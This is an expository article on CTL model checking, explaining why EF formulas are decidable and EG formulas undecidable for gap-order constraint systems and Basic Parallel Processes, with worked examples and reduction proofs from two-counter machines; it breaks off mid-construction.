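# EF and EG model checking for infinite-state systems, and what their different decidability means for verifying learned agents

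## What do EF and EG say, and which of them is a safety property?

Model checking automatically determines whether a system has a property. Someone writes a precise model of the system and a logical formula for the property, and an algorithm checks whether the formula is true of the model. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson started the field in the early 1980s, as did Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis. EF and EG are operators of computation tree logic (CTL), the logic Clarke and Emerson used. EF p means that some possible run of the system reaches a state where p is true. EG p means that p stays true forever in some possible run.

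If a system has finitely many states, an algorithm can check both EF and EG formulas. If it has infinitely many, as it does with even one unbounded counter, an algorithm may be able to check one kind but not the other. Mayr and Totzke (2013), in *Branching-Time Model Checking Gap-Order Constraint Systems (Extended Version)*, proved that for a certain class of programs over the integers, an algorithm can check every formula built from EF, but no algorithm can check every formula built from EG. A trained agent whose memory can grow without limit is also an infinite-state system. What the result means for checking such agents depends largely on which operator expresses safety, and EG is easily mistaken for that operator.

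### A program with one counter

A transition system is a set of states, possibly infinite, with a relation that fixes which state can follow which. Take a small program that collects jobs and then works through them. Its state consists of a mode (collect, drain or idle) and a counter n of waiting jobs. It has five moves:

- add: from (collect, n) to (collect, n + 1)
- switch: from (collect, n) to (drain, n)
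- remove: from (drain, n) to (drain, n − 1), if n is above 0
- finish: from (drain, 0) to (idle, 0)
- rest: from (idle, 0) to (idle, 0)

In collect mode the program can add or switch, and the model doesn't specify which. A run is a sequence of states in which each state follows from the previous one by one of the moves. In one run from (collect, 0), the program switches immediately, finishes and rests forever, while in another it adds forever.

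All the runs from one state together form a tree. Katoen (2019), in *Computation Tree Logic*, obtains it by unfolding the transition system: the starting state is the root, its possible successors are the children, their successors come below them, and so on. Here the root (collect, 0) has the children (collect, 1) and (drain, 0). The first of these branches again, and the second leads down a single path of idle states that never ends. The four operators describe this tree from the point of view of its root:

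- EF p holds at a state if some run from there reaches a state where p is true. This is reachability.
- AG p holds if p is true in every state reachable from there, including the state itself.
- EG p holds if some infinite run from there keeps p true at every step.
- AF p holds if every run from there eventually reaches a state where p is true. This is inevitability.

The first letter tells whether one run is enough (E, "exists") or all of them count (A). The second tells whether p has to be true at some point (F, "finally") or throughout (G, "globally"). At the state (collect, 0), with two different conditions for p, the operators come out like this:

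| | p is "the program is idle" | p is "n is at most 3" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EF p | true: switch, then finish | true: n is 0 already |
| AG p | false: it is not idle now | false: four adds make n equal 4 |
| EG p | false: it is not idle now | true: switch, finish, rest forever |
| AF p | false: it may add forever | true: n is 0 already |

Two equivalences, or dualities, tie the operators together:

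AG p = not EF not p

AF p = not EG not p

Both equivalences follow from the definitions. A condition p holds in every reachable state exactly when no reachable state violates it. In the program, AG "n is at most 3" is false because EF "n is at least 4" is true, and AF "idle" is false because EG "not idle" is true. An algorithm for EF questions can therefore answer AG p by checking EF "not p" and reversing the answer. An algorithm for EG questions can answer AF questions in the same way, but neither equivalence lets an algorithm for EF answer EG questions.

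### Two meanings of "invariant"

Suppose the buffer behind the counter has room for three jobs, and a fourth corrupts memory. EG "n is at most 3" is true at the start, but it means only that the program *can* run without overflowing. Someone who reads G as "always" could mistake this for proof that the program is safe. The engineer needs to check AG "n is at most 3", which is false because the program can also overflow after four steps.

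In ordinary English, "p is an invariant" could mean that p stays true on every run or that it stays true on some particular run. The standard textbook by Baier and Katoen, in pages reproduced in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020), uses "invariantly" for AG and "potentially always" for EG. In verification, "invariant" normally has the AG sense. For example, a safety requirement in Mitra's lecture slides names a set of unsafe states that the system must never reach, and one way to establish it is to find a set that contains every reachable state and no unsafe state.

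The ordinary safety property, "nothing bad ever happens on any run", is AG "not bad", which is the negation of EF "bad". Checking it means looking for a run that reaches a bad state. This is an EF problem, so a proof that EG is undecidable does not show that checking safety is undecidable.

AG and EG also behave differently when requirements are combined. Katoen lists the law that AG of "p and q" is equivalent to AG p together with AG q, so a team can verify safety properties one at a time and then assert them all. The corresponding law fails for EG. In the job program at (collect, 0), EG "n is at most 3" and EG "not idle" are both true, but on different runs. EG of both at once is false because the only way never to become idle is to stay in collect mode forever, and each step there adds a job, so n eventually exceeds 3.

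EG p is the right formula when somebody controls all the choices and wants to know whether p can be kept true forever. When the environment or an adversary makes the choices, the existence of one such run gives little assurance. EG also matters because AF q, which means that q eventually holds on every run, is the negation of EG ¬q. Any requirement that something must eventually happen, such as every request getting an answer, contains an AF.

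### One question or a whole logic

"EF is decidable" can refer to single questions of the form EF p, where p is a plain condition on the state, such as "n is at least 4", or to the *logic* EF, which allows much more. Göller's *Computational Aspects of Infinite-State Verification* (2014) gives the logic's grammar, which builds formulas from "true" using negation, conjunction, EF, and a one-step operator for each kind of move. For a move a, applying this operator to a formula means that some a-move leads to a state where the formula holds. Applied to "true", it means only that an a-move is possible. Even these one-step tests can reveal a lot about a state. In the job program, the test "a finish move is possible" holds only at (drain, 0), so it detects an empty counter without referring to the counter.

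Nesting these operators can express more properties. For example, AG EF "idle" means that from every reachable state, it is still possible to become idle. This is true of the job program, because it can always switch, drain and finish. AF "idle" is false there, since the program may keep adding forever. Written with EF alone, the nested formula is "not EF not EF idle", which puts one reachability question inside another. Katoen proves that no formula of linear temporal logic, the other standard logic for such properties, expresses this kind of requirement. Linear temporal logic describes runs one at a time, and the run that adds forever never becomes idle. The nested formula is still true because other branches leading to idle are available from every state on that run.

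The logic EG has the same grammar as the logic EF, with the operator EG in place of EF. Both logics have negation, so the logic EF can express AG and the logic EG can express AF.

The difference between a single question and a whole logic matters for Petri nets, a standard model of parallel processes. In a Petri net, tokens sit in places, and each transition takes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others. Each place is in effect a counter that transitions cannot test for zero. An algorithm can decide whether a Petri net can reach a particular arrangement of tokens, but Göller notes that the logic EF is undecidable for Petri nets. Mayr (2001), in *Decidability of model checking with the temporal logic EF*, determined exactly where EF becomes undecidable in a hierarchy of system classes that includes Petri nets. Checking a plain safety property requires only the single reachability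 question, so the undecidability of the whole logic need not be a problem. Similarly, if the logic EG is undecidable, an algorithm can still answer many single EG questions.

### Runs that stop

Authors disagree about what counts as a run, and the disagreement can change answers. If the job program had a sixth move, from (collect, 4) to a crash state with no moves out of it, whether EF "crash" is true at the start would depend on the definition of a run.

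Mayr and Totzke define EF over finite runs and EG over infinite ones, so EF "crash" is true if the system can reach a crash that stops everything. *Model Checking Basic Parallel Processes* (2011), an assignment from the MPRI master's programme in Paris, defines both operators over infinite runs only. Taken literally, this makes EF "crash" false, since no infinite run passes through a state where everything stops. That would be a bad definition for safety, because the worst states are often the ones from which nothing further happens.

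Esparza's *Decidability and complexity of Petri net problems* uses a third convention, which counts maximal runs: the infinite runs and those that end in a state with no moves. The choice of convention affects EG and AF. At the crash state, EG "not idle" is true under Esparza's convention, because the run has already stopped and never becomes idle. If only infinite runs count, EG "not idle" is false there, so by duality AF "idle" is true, and a crashed program counts as one that will inevitably become idle. Farzan and Katoen avoid the issue by considering only systems without dead ends. Any system can be put in that form by adding a "rest" move to each dead end. This is equivalent to adopting Esparza's convention, except that it changes the value of a formula that tests whether any move is possible.

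### Why infinitely many states make a difference

The model checking problem is to decide, given a description of a system, a state and a formula, whether the state satisfies the formula. For finite systems, an algorithm can decide this for any CTL formula in time polynomial in the size of the system and the formula.

Esparza's treatment of Petri nets with at most one token per place shows why finitely many states make exhaustive search possible. Such a net with k places has at most 2^k states. If a run to a p-state is longer than that, it visits some state twice, and cutting out the stretch between the two visits leaves a shorter run to the same p-state. Repeating this removes all repetitions, so a search for EF p never has to look at runs longer than the number of states. A similar argument works for EG p. A run that keeps p true for more steps than there are states must revisit a state,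 and the system can repeat that loop forever with p still true.

Both arguments fail for the job program. The run that keeps adding never repeats a state, so checking runs up to any fixed length can't rule out a longer run that reaches p. A long stretch of p also doesn't mean that p can hold forever. From (drain, 1000000), the program stays "not idle" for a million steps and then becomes idle.

A level-by-level search of the tree will still find p and stop if some run reaches it, but may go on forever if none does. A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts on every yes-instance but may run forever on no-instances. EF p is semi-decidable for any system whose moves an algorithm can list and whose states it can test for p. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right yes or no. Deciding EF p also requires a way to confirm in finite time that p is unreachable.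 In the job program, a person can easily see that "n is negative" is unreachable, because the states with n at least 0 include the start and no move leads out of them.

With EG, search helps with the other answer, at least when every state has only finitely many successors. In that case, if no infinite run keeps p true, the part of the tree where p has held so far is finite, and the search will exhaust it. The formula EG "n is at most 3 and not idle" fails in this way: from (collect, 0) only eight states meet the condition, four in each mode, and every run through them soon breaks it. When EG p is true, though, the search just keeps going deeper. (The systems of Mayr and Totzke allow infinitely many successors for a single state, so for them even this half is not available.)

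Decidability is a property of a class of systems. For one fixed system and one formula, the answer is either yes or no, so a program that prints it exists. "EG is undecidable for this class" means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every system in the class and every formula of the logic.

### Two-counter machines and reductions

Proofs of undecidability usually start from a problem already known to be undecidable. In this field, that tends to be the halting problem for two-counter machines, which Marvin Minsky studied in the 1960s. A two-counter machine is a finite program with two counters that start at 0 and can hold any natural number. In MPRI's version, every state except the halting state has one instruction. The instruction either adds one to a counter and goes to a given state, or tests a counter for zero, goes to one state if it is zero, and otherwise subtracts one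 and goes to another.

A two-counter machine is as powerful as any computer, because a programmer can store several numbers in one counter as exponents of different primes and use the other counter as scratch space for multiplying and dividing. So no algorithm can tell, for every two-counter machine, whether it will halt.

Whether a machine can reach its halting state is an EF question, so even a single EF question is undecidable for two-counter machines. EG is undecidable too, because the machine has only one run, which makes "never halts" the same as EG "not halted". EF and EG can differ in decidability only for systems weak enough that reachability is decidable.

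A reduction can show that a logic is undecidable for such a weaker class. The reduction is an algorithm that turns any two-counter machine M into a system S from the class and a formula that is true of S exactly when M never halts. If a model checker could decide every formula of the logic on every system in the class, running it on S and this formula would decide whether M halts. No algorithm can decide that for every M, so no such model checker exists.

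S is too weak to simulate M exactly. Esparza handles this problem for Petri nets, which cannot test for zero, by having the net choose a branch nondeterministically wherever the counter program tests a counter. The net then has one faithful run, which follows the program step by step, and many runs that take a wrong branch somewhere, so the formula has to distinguish the faithful run from the others. Mayr and Totzke use the same approach in their undecidability proof. EG suits it well because the formula must require that a single infinite run is faithful at every step and never halts.

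## How can reachability be decided over infinitely many states?

A forward search can't always decide EF p on an infinite system, because it may keep finding new states forever. Algorithms therefore often work backward from the target, handling whole sets of states at a time.

Let T be the set of states where p is true, and let Pre(S) be the set of states that can reach S in one step. Backward search starts with T, adds Pre(T), then adds the predecessors of the states it has just added, and so on. After n rounds, it has collected every state that can reach T in at most n steps. If a round adds no new states, no later round will, so the collected set, Pre*(T), contains exactly the states where EF p is true. The algorithm then only has to check whether the starting state is in this set.

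When p describes something bad, the states outside Pre*(T) can be used to prove safety. None of them has a step into Pre*(T), since a state with such a step would itself belong to Pre*(T). If they include all the starting states, they form an *inductive invariant*, which is a set that contains the starting states and that no step leaves.

These sets are usually infinite, so the algorithm has to store finite descriptions of them, such as "y is at least 1". The method needs three things from the descriptions:

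- From a description of S, an algorithm can compute a description of Pre(S).
- From a description of S, an algorithm can compute a description of its complement, the states outside S. A single question EF p doesn't need this, but the logic EF allows "not EF p" inside another EF.
- The search always gets to a round that adds nothing new, and the algorithm can recognise that round.

For two-counter machines, formulas about integers and addition meet the first two conditions. The third condition, that the search stops, must then fail for some machines, because otherwise the search would decide whether any two-counter machine halts, which no algorithm can do. A decidable class needs steps restricted enough that the search always stops.

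### Gap-order constraint systems

Mayr and Totzke studied gap-order constraint systems (GCS). A GCS has a finite set of integer variables, and a state gives each variable a value. Each kind of step is defined by a conjunction of clauses of the form u − v ≥ k, where u and v are old values, new values or constants, and k is a non-negative integer. For example, if x′ is the new value of x, then x′ − x ≥ 1 means that x grows by at least 1. The system can move from one state to another if their values satisfy every clause in at least one of these conjunctions.

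Such clauses can test for zero, because x − 0 ≥ 0 and 0 − x ≥ 0 together force x to be 0. They can also keep a variable unchanged. They can't express "x grows by exactly 1", because that would require x − x′ ≥ −1, and the constant on the right can't be negative. More generally, a GCS can require one value to exceed another by at least k, but it can't limit the difference to at most k when k is positive.

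The job program from the previous section therefore has only an approximate counterpart as a GCS. An extra variable can hold the mode, "add" becomes n′ > n, and "remove" becomes n > n′ ≥ 0. The resulting system has all the runs of the original program, plus others in which one move adds or removes several jobs. *Verification of gap-order constraint abstractions of counter systems* (Bozzelli and Pinchinat, 2012) likewise treats GCS as an abstract model of counter machines.

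If the GCS can't reach a bad state, the program can't either, but the GCS may reach bad states that the program can't. For example, if the program could add only one job before switching, n would never exceed 1, but the GCS could still jump to n = 1000 in a single move, so the check would raise a false alarm. Nested formulas such as AG EF "idle" need more care, since they could be true of the GCS only because of runs that the program doesn't have.

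### A search by hand

Mayr and Totzke give a small example with two variables, x and y, and two kinds of step:

- X-step: x > x′ ≥ 0 and y′ = y
- Y-step: y > y′ ≥ 0 and x′ ≥ x

An X-step lowers x and keeps y. A Y-step lowers y and may raise x to any value. From the state (x, y) = (0, 1), a Y-step can lead to (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on, so it has infinitely many successors. Every run from (0, 1) ends, but the length of these runs has no upper bound, because the Y-step can raise x to any value and X-steps can then lower it by one at a time.

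Suppose the bad states are those with x ≥ 1 and y = 0. An X-step lowers x and leaves y unchanged, so it can reach a bad state only from a state with x ≥ 2 and y = 0. Those states are already bad, so X-steps add no new states. A Y-step must lower y to 0 to reach a bad state, so it must start with y ≥ 1. The starting value of x doesn't matter because the step can raise x as far as necessary. Y-steps therefore add every state with y ≥ 1.

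The search then has to go back from y ≥ 1:

| Set | Predecessors by an X-step | Predecessors by a Y-step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x ≥ 1 and y = 0 | x ≥ 2 and y = 0: nothing new | y ≥ 1: new |
| y ≥ 1 | x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1: nothing new | y ≥ 2: nothing new |

The search stops here. A bad state is reachable exactly from the states where y ≥ 1, or where y = 0 and x ≥ 1. The state (0, 1) is unsafe because one Y-step can take it to (1, 0). The state (0, 0) is safe because no step is possible there. The state (5, −1) can take up to five X-steps, but it is also safe because X-steps don't change y and no Y-step is possible when y is negative.

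### The same calculation with graphs

To automate this, Mayr and Totzke represent a conjunction of clauses as a *monotonicity graph*. Its nodes are the variables and constants, and an edge from u to v with weight k means u − v ≥ k. If u − v ≥ k and v − w ≥ m, then u − w ≥ k + m, so adding the weights along any path gives another valid clause. The *closure* of the graph records the weight of the heaviest path between each pair of nodes. A cycle with positive total weight would make some value larger than itself, so a graph with such a cycle describes the empty set. A finite list of graphs describes the union of their sets.

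The algorithm computes predecessors by *composition*. It primes the variables in the target's graph, because the target restricts the values after the step. It then overlays this graph on the step's graph, takes the closure and deletes the primed variables.

For the X-step above, the path from x to x′ to 0 has weight 1 from the step and 1 from the target, so x ≥ 2. The paths from y to y′ to 0 and back give y = 0. For the Y-step, the path from y to y′ to 0 gives y ≥ 1. No edge leads into x′ because nothing limits the new x from above, so the old x remains unrestricted.

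Deleting the primed variables loses no information. A suitable integer for x′ exists if and only if each of its lower bounds is at most each of its upper bounds, and the closure already contains a clause for every such pair of bounds.

### Why the search stops

The proof of termination compares graphs by their weights. Larger weights mean stricter constraints, so if every weight in a new graph is at least as large as the matching weight in an earlier graph, the set of states the new graph represents is contained in the earlier graph's set. Any state that can reach the new set can therefore also reach the earlier one, and the search can abandon that branch.

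It remains to show that every branch eventually produces such a graph. Mayr and Totzke use Dickson's lemma, which concerns lists of natural numbers of some fixed length. In every infinite sequence of such lists, some later list is at least as large as an earlier one in every position. For lists of length 1, this holds because natural numbers can't decrease forever. For the same reason, any infinite sequence of natural numbers has an infinite subsequence that never decreases. For longer lists, one can choose such a subsequence for the first position, then choose within it for the second position, and so on. An ordering is a *well-quasi-order* if every infinite sequence contains an earlier element that is at most as large as a later one.

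The weights of a graph with N nodes form a list of length N², with one entry for each possible edge. If all the weights stay above a fixed bound, adding a constant turns any negative ones into natural numbers. The smallest number, 0, can stand for a missing edge. Dickson's lemma then applies, so every branch of the search ends. Since a GCS has only finitely many kinds of step, the whole search tree is finite.

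The argument depends on the bound. Suppose a step could subtract exactly 1 from x and leave y unchanged. Starting from the target x = y, the search would find x = y + 1, then x = y + 2, and so on forever. None of these sets contains another. Their graphs have weights k and −k for ever larger k, so no single bound holds for all of them.

Mayr and Totzke define the *degree* of a graph as the size of its most negative weight, or 0 if it has no negative weight. They prove that composing a graph with a GCS step never raises its degree. This is clear for a graph of degree 0, such as the target in the example, because the step's weights aren't negative either, and sums of non-negative weights can't be negative.

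The lemma as stated isn't quite right for higher degrees. For example, the target x − y ≥ −1 and y − z ≥ −1 has degree 1. If a step keeps x and z but lets y change freely, a state can enter the target in that step exactly when x − z ≥ −2, which has degree 2.

The theorem still holds, because the proof only needs some fixed bound. When the graphs for a sequence of steps are stacked on top of a target graph of degree n, only the target's own edges can have negative weights, and none is below −n. If a path connects two nodes, so does a path that visits no node twice. Such a path uses at most N − 1 of the target's edges, where N is the number of variables and constants. The heaviest path therefore has weight at least −n(N − 1), no matter how many steps the search goes back.

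The same argument doesn't work for an iteration that shrinks a set, as the natural one for EG does. For example, the sets x ≥ 0, x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2 and so on shrink forever.

### From one question to the whole logic

The method so far decides single reachability questions. To evaluate a formula of the logic EF, the algorithm starts with the innermost subformulas and works outward, computing the set of states where each one is true. It intersects sets for a conjunction, applies composition once for a one-step operator, and runs a backward search for each EF operator.

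To handle negation, the algorithm must describe the complement of a set of states. The clause x − y ≥ 5 fails exactly when y − x ≥ −4, so the complement can also be described, but its degree has risen from 0 to 4. The descriptions must therefore allow negative weights, even though the steps of a GCS can't have them. Every backward search still stops, because a formula contains only finitely many negations and each search starts from graphs of finite degree. Mayr and Totzke conclude that the logic EF is decidable for GCS and that the algorithm can compute a description of all the states satisfying a given formula.

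The countdown example shows how nesting works. Let T again be the set x ≥ 1 and y = 0. The states satisfying "not EF T" are the safe ones, which have either y ≤ −1, or both x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0. To evaluate EF not EF T, the algorithm searches backwards from these states. X-steps add the states with x ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0, and Y-steps then add those with y ≥ 1. Together with the safe states, these cover every state. The system can therefore always reach a state from which T is unreachable, so AG EF T is false everywhere.

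The whole logic also makes it possible to compare a GCS with a finite-state specification. Two states are *weakly bisimilar* if each can match the other's visible moves, with any number of internal moves in between, and the resulting states can go on matching each other in the same way. For every state of a finite system, some EF formula is true of exactly the states weakly bisimilar to it. Mayr and Totzke use these formulas to show that weak bisimilarity between a GCS and a finite-state system is decidable.

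Dickson's lemma guarantees that the search ends but gives no useful bound on how long it takes. Mayr and Totzke derive a bound from a family of functions in which F₀(x) is x + 1 and each later function applies the previous one x + 1 times, starting from x. So F₁(x) is 2x + 1, F₂ grows exponentially, and F₃ grows like a tower of exponentials. Their bound on memory, which they call crude, uses the function with index N² + 4. For the countdown system N is 3, so the bound is F₁₃ of a number above two billion, although the search by hand took four predecessor calculations.

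A single reachability question has a much lower complexity bound. Bozzelli and Pinchinat show that an algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether a GCS can reach a state that satisfies a given conjunction of positive clauses. This puts the question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Mayr and Totzke show that programs with only true-or-false variables can evaluate quantified Boolean formulas, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. A GCS can simulate these programs directly, so the single question is PSPACE-complete for GCS. For the whole logic, Mayr and Totzke left a gap between PSPACE and the enormous upper bound given earlier.

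### Basic Parallel Processes

The other main example, the *Basic Parallel Process* (BPP), needs no backward search. A BPP is a collection of processes, each of one of finitely many types. Each rule involves only one process, which performs an action and turns into zero or more processes, so processes never synchronise. A state is the number of processes of each type. A BPP can be viewed as a Petri net in which every transition takes a token from exactly one place.

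A BPP and a GCS have nearly opposite strengths. A BPP rule can add or remove exactly one process, but it can't depend on a type being absent, so a BPP can't test for zero.

Zhao, Tan and Li (2021), in *BPPChecker*, use a BPP with three types and these rules:

- r₁: X₁ becomes X₂ and X₃
- r₂: X₂ becomes X₁ and X₂
- r₃: X₃ becomes X₁

Suppose it starts with a single X₁. If a run uses the rules a, b and c times, the numbers of processes at the end are

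- X₁: 1 − a + b + c
- X₂: a
- X₃: a − c

These totals don't depend on the order of the rules, so one can test whether a state is reachable by looking for natural numbers a, b and c that produce the right totals. However, some solutions don't correspond to any possible sequence of rules. For the state with two X₁ and nothing else, the equations have the solution a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, which is impossible because it uses r₂ once without ever having an X₂.

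A second condition rules out such solutions by requiring that every rule in the solution apply to a type that is either present at the start or can be produced from the starting types by a chain of other rules in the solution. Esparza (1997) characterised the reachable states of such nets structurally, and Zhao and colleagues write out constraints of this kind in full. Their tool passes them to Z3, a program that searches for numbers that satisfy logical and arithmetical constraints.

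In the example, the reachable states are the starting state and all states with at least one X₂, no more X₃ than X₂, and at least one X₁ or X₃. A few inequalities completely describe this infinite set. Sets like this are *semilinear*. A linear set contains every vector formed by adding whole-number multiples of finitely many given vectors to one fixed vector, and a semilinear set is a finite union of linear sets.

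Semilinear sets are exactly the sets definable in Presburger arithmetic, the first-order theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication. This theory is decidable, and Esparza and Nielsen (2024), in *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets*, a survey written in the 1990s, explain how to use this to decide EF formulas. They leave the starting numbers as variables, so that a single formula R(m, m′) expresses that state m can reach state m′. Then "EF p is true at m" becomes "there is an m′ such that R(m, m′) and p is true at m′". Negation and conjunction carry over unchanged, and a one-step operator becomes a statement about adding and subtracting processes. The whole question is then one sentence of Presburger arithmetic, and an algorithm can decide whether it is true.

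Presburger arithmetic handles complements and termination here, which had to be proved separately for GCS. But the method works only if the reachable states have a Presburger description, and for Petri nets in general they may not. Esparza and Nielsen note that a net with only six places can have a reachable set that isn't semilinear.

### NP-complete or PSPACE-complete?

Deciding whether a BPP can reach a given state is NP-complete, as Esparza proved. Deciding arbitrary formulas of the logic EF on BPP is PSPACE-complete, as Mayr proved in *Weak bisimulation and model checking for Basic Parallel Processes* (1996). Zhao and colleagues state that model checking "EF-formulas" is NP-complete, but their definition allows nested formulas with negation. Unless NP and PSPACE are equal, their claim is correct only for the single reachability question.

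A construction in MPRI's assignment illustrates the difference. It starts from a Boolean formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The BPP creates one process for each variable. Each variable process takes the value true or false, then turns into a set of processes, one for each clause that the value satisfies. These clause processes stay forever, and each performs an action that identifies its clause.

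To decide whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, it is enough to ask whether the BPP can reach a state in which every clause has at least one process. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so answering this single reachability question is NP-hard.

Now suppose the Boolean formula has quantifiers, as in "there is a value of x₁ such that for every value of x₂ there is a value of x₃", and so on. One-step operators can follow the same pattern. Some x₁-move must lead to a state from which every x₂-move leads to a state from which some x₃-move continues the pattern, until all the clause actions are possible at the end. Negation can express "every move does" as "no move fails to". Evaluating quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-complete, so model checking the logic EF is PSPACE-hard. The formula doesn't use the operator EF, and the relevant runs have only one more step than there are variables,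 so the extra difficulty comes entirely from nesting.

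## Why is EG undecidable where EF is decidable?

Neither a GCS nor a BPP can follow a two-counter machine exactly, because a GCS can't make a counter rise by exactly 1 and a BPP can't test a counter for zero. Both can still follow it loosely. One run, called *honest* (or faithful), copies the machine step by step, while other runs *cheat*, meaning they depart from the machine's program somewhere.

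Suppose that a formula can detect every cheat from the states along the run, and let p be "no sign of cheating, and not halted". Only the honest run can satisfy p forever, so EG p is true exactly when the machine runs forever. An algorithm for EG would therefore solve the halting problem.

Before the proofs in this section, Petr Jančar had already used Petri nets that loosely simulate counter machines. Esparza and Nielsen recount that he used them in 1993 to prove that several kinds of equivalence between nets are undecidable. His proofs build two variants of the simulating net that are equivalent exactly when the machine does not halt. The proofs for EG use a formula instead of comparing two nets.

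A small machine shows why it's necessary to exclude cheating. Its counter x₁ starts at 0, and it begins with instruction a:

- a: add one to x₁ and go to b
- b: if x₁ is 0, halt; otherwise subtract one and go to c
- c: if x₁ is 0, halt; otherwise subtract one and go to d
- d: add one to x₁ and go to d

The machine raises x₁ to 1, lowers it to 0 and halts at c. But if a loose simulation raises x₁ to 2 in the first step, x₁ is still 1 at c, so the run goes on to d and adds forever. EG "not halted" is then true of the simulation even though the machine halts.

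Cheating can also give the wrong answer to an EF question. If c went to d on zero and halted otherwise, the machine would never halt, but the same cheat would make EF "halted" true.

### How a GCS can expose a wrong step

In the GCS, two variables x₁ and x₂ hold the counters, and another variable holds the current instruction. Tests for zero are exact, because x₁ = 0 and x₁ > 0 are both gap-order constraints. Adding or subtracting exactly 1 is harder, so Mayr and Totzke use two more variables, y and z, and an error state, err.

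An instruction p that adds one to x₁ and goes to q becomes three kinds of step, with an intermediate state check(p):

- raise, from p to check(p): x₁′ > x₁ and y′ = x₁
- proceed, from check(p) to q: x₁′ = x₁
- error, from check(p) to err: y < z′ < x₁

All three leave x₂ unchanged. The raise can increase x₁ by any amount, and y stores the old value. The error step needs a new value for z that lies strictly between the old and new values of x₁. Since all the variables are integers, such a value exists only if x₁ rose by at least 2:

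| x₁ rises from 3 to | Value of y | Possible values for z′ | Is the error step possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | none | no |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | 4 or 5 | yes |

Mayr and Totzke say only that subtraction is analogous. The first step requires x₁ > x₁′ ≥ 0 and again sets y′ = x₁, and the error step requires x₁ < z′ < y. If x₁ falls from 3 to 2, no integer z′ satisfies this condition, but if it falls to 0, z′ can be 1 or 2.

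Each instruction needs its own intermediate state, even when two instructions lead to the same state q. Mayr and Totzke name theirs after the target, as to_q, which could suggest that the two may share one. Suppose they did, and that one adds to x₁ and the other to x₂. After x₂ correctly rises from 0 to 1, y is 0. If x₁ is 5, the error step for x₁ would then be possible even though the simulation has been correct so far.

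The formula to check is

EG (not halted, and no step to err is possible)

The second condition is a one-step test. A cheating run doesn't have to take the error step, and it will usually proceed to q without taking it. The formula still excludes the run, because the error step was *possible* at one of its states.

It remains to prove that the formula is true at the start exactly when the machine never halts.

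Suppose first that the machine never halts. Then the honest run is infinite and never reaches the halting state. Error steps start only from intermediate states, and whenever the honest run is in an intermediate state, the counter has just changed by exactly 1. So no error step is possible from any state on the honest run, and the formula is true.

Now suppose the formula is true. Then some infinite run never halts and never visits a state from which an error step is possible. Every addition and subtraction in this run must therefore be by exactly 1, and zero tests are always exact, so the run copies the machine. Since the machine is deterministic, it has only one run, so it never halts either.

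The formula is correctly false for the machine with instructions a to d. The honest run reaches the halting state. The run that raises x₁ from 0 to 2 fails at check(a), because z′ can be 1 there.

The proof also shows that the logic EG is not even semi-decidable for GCS, meaning that no algorithm can confirm every true EG formula. The formula in the proof is true exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could confirm it whenever it was true would also confirm non-halting. One could then decide the halting problem by running that algorithm alongside the machine itself and waiting for one of them to stop.

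### Why EF can't use the same trick

A GCS can make a step conditional on cheating but not on its absence, because x₁ − y ≥ 2 is a gap-order clause and its negation, x₁ − y ≤ 1, is not. The GCS can therefore offer an extra step after a cheat, but it can't block the ordinary step to q. The formula has to supply the missing negation at every intermediate state the run passes through.

EG can do this because it puts a condition on every state of a run, while EF puts one only on the last state. EF "halted" is true if any run halts, including one that cheated earlier. Adding nested EF formulas to the condition on the last state wouldn't help, because they only describe what can happen next, and by then y may have a new value, leaving no evidence of the cheat. Giving the GCS a variable to record cheats wouldn't help either, since a run could always take the step that records nothing.

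This explains only why the obvious attempts fail. Every attempt must fail because the logic EF has a decision procedure, and any construction that worked would turn that procedure into an algorithm for the halting problem.

Full CTL has another operator that constrains the states along a run, E(p U q), where U stands for "until". It means that some run reaches a q-state and p is true at every state before it. Mayr and Totzke report that Karlis Čerāns had already proved in 1994 that full CTL is undecidable for *integral relational automata*, a subclass of GCS whose constraints can compare two values but can't require a gap larger than 1. That result holds even without one-step operators.

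Mayr and Totzke's construction uses z to stay within this subclass. In their version of the logic, formulas can contain gap clauses, so "not x₁ − y ≥ 2" could replace the test for an error step. With z, the construction needs only comparisons such as y < z′ and z′ < x₁.

### What goes wrong with an algorithm for EG

The natural procedure for EG p starts with all the states where p is true and repeatedly discards those with no successor left in the set, whereas the backward search for EF adds states. For a GCS, each round can be computed with the same graphs as before, but the procedure may never finish.

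Take a machine that subtracts one from x₁ until x₁ is 0 and then halts. It halts from every starting value, so the EG formula is false everywhere. From a starting value of n, the honest run takes n subtractions to halt, and the number of rounds the procedure needs to discard that starting state grows with n. After any number of rounds, the set still contains all sufficiently large starting values, so the procedure never finishes.

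A person can see the answer for this machine at once, and a cleverer algorithm might too. But no algorithm can do so in general, even when the system and the formula are fixed and only the starting state varies. Some two-counter machines are universal: they can run any program encoded in a counter's starting value. No algorithm can tell which starting values make such a machine halt, so none can decide in which states of its GCS the formula is true.

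Therefore, no combination of gap clauses describes this set of states. If one did, an algorithm could decide whether a state belongs to the set by checking the clauses. For an EF formula, gap clauses can always describe the set of states that satisfy it.

### Counters made of parallel processes

The proof for BPP has to work around different weaknesses. It represents a counter with value n by n copies of a process, here called *units*. Another process, the *control*, tracks the current instruction. The control can add exactly one to a counter by spawning a new unit as it moves to the next instruction.

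Testing and subtracting are harder because processes in a BPP never synchronise, so the control can't test whether any units exist or remove one. A unit can disappear only by its own move, and nothing in the BPP connects that move to the control's moves.

In *On the model checking problem for branching time logics and Basic Parallel Processes* (1995), Esparza and Kiehn use the formula to make the connection, which requires splitting actions into stages. They credit the idea to Hirshfeld's *Petri nets and the equivalence problem* (1994), which proves that no algorithm can decide whether two BPPs can perform the same sequences of actions.

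The stages are necessary because a one-step test can detect whether a process of some type is present, but not how many there are. If a unit vanished in a single move, a BPP with five units and one with four would allow the same moves. A run could then remove two units, or none, where the machine subtracts one, and no one-step test would detect the difference. When a unit passes through several stages before it disappears, a one-step test can distinguish the states in between from the others.

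MPRI's assignment has a cleaner version of the construction. With words in place of its symbols, a unit goes through these stages:

fresh → marked → spent → gone

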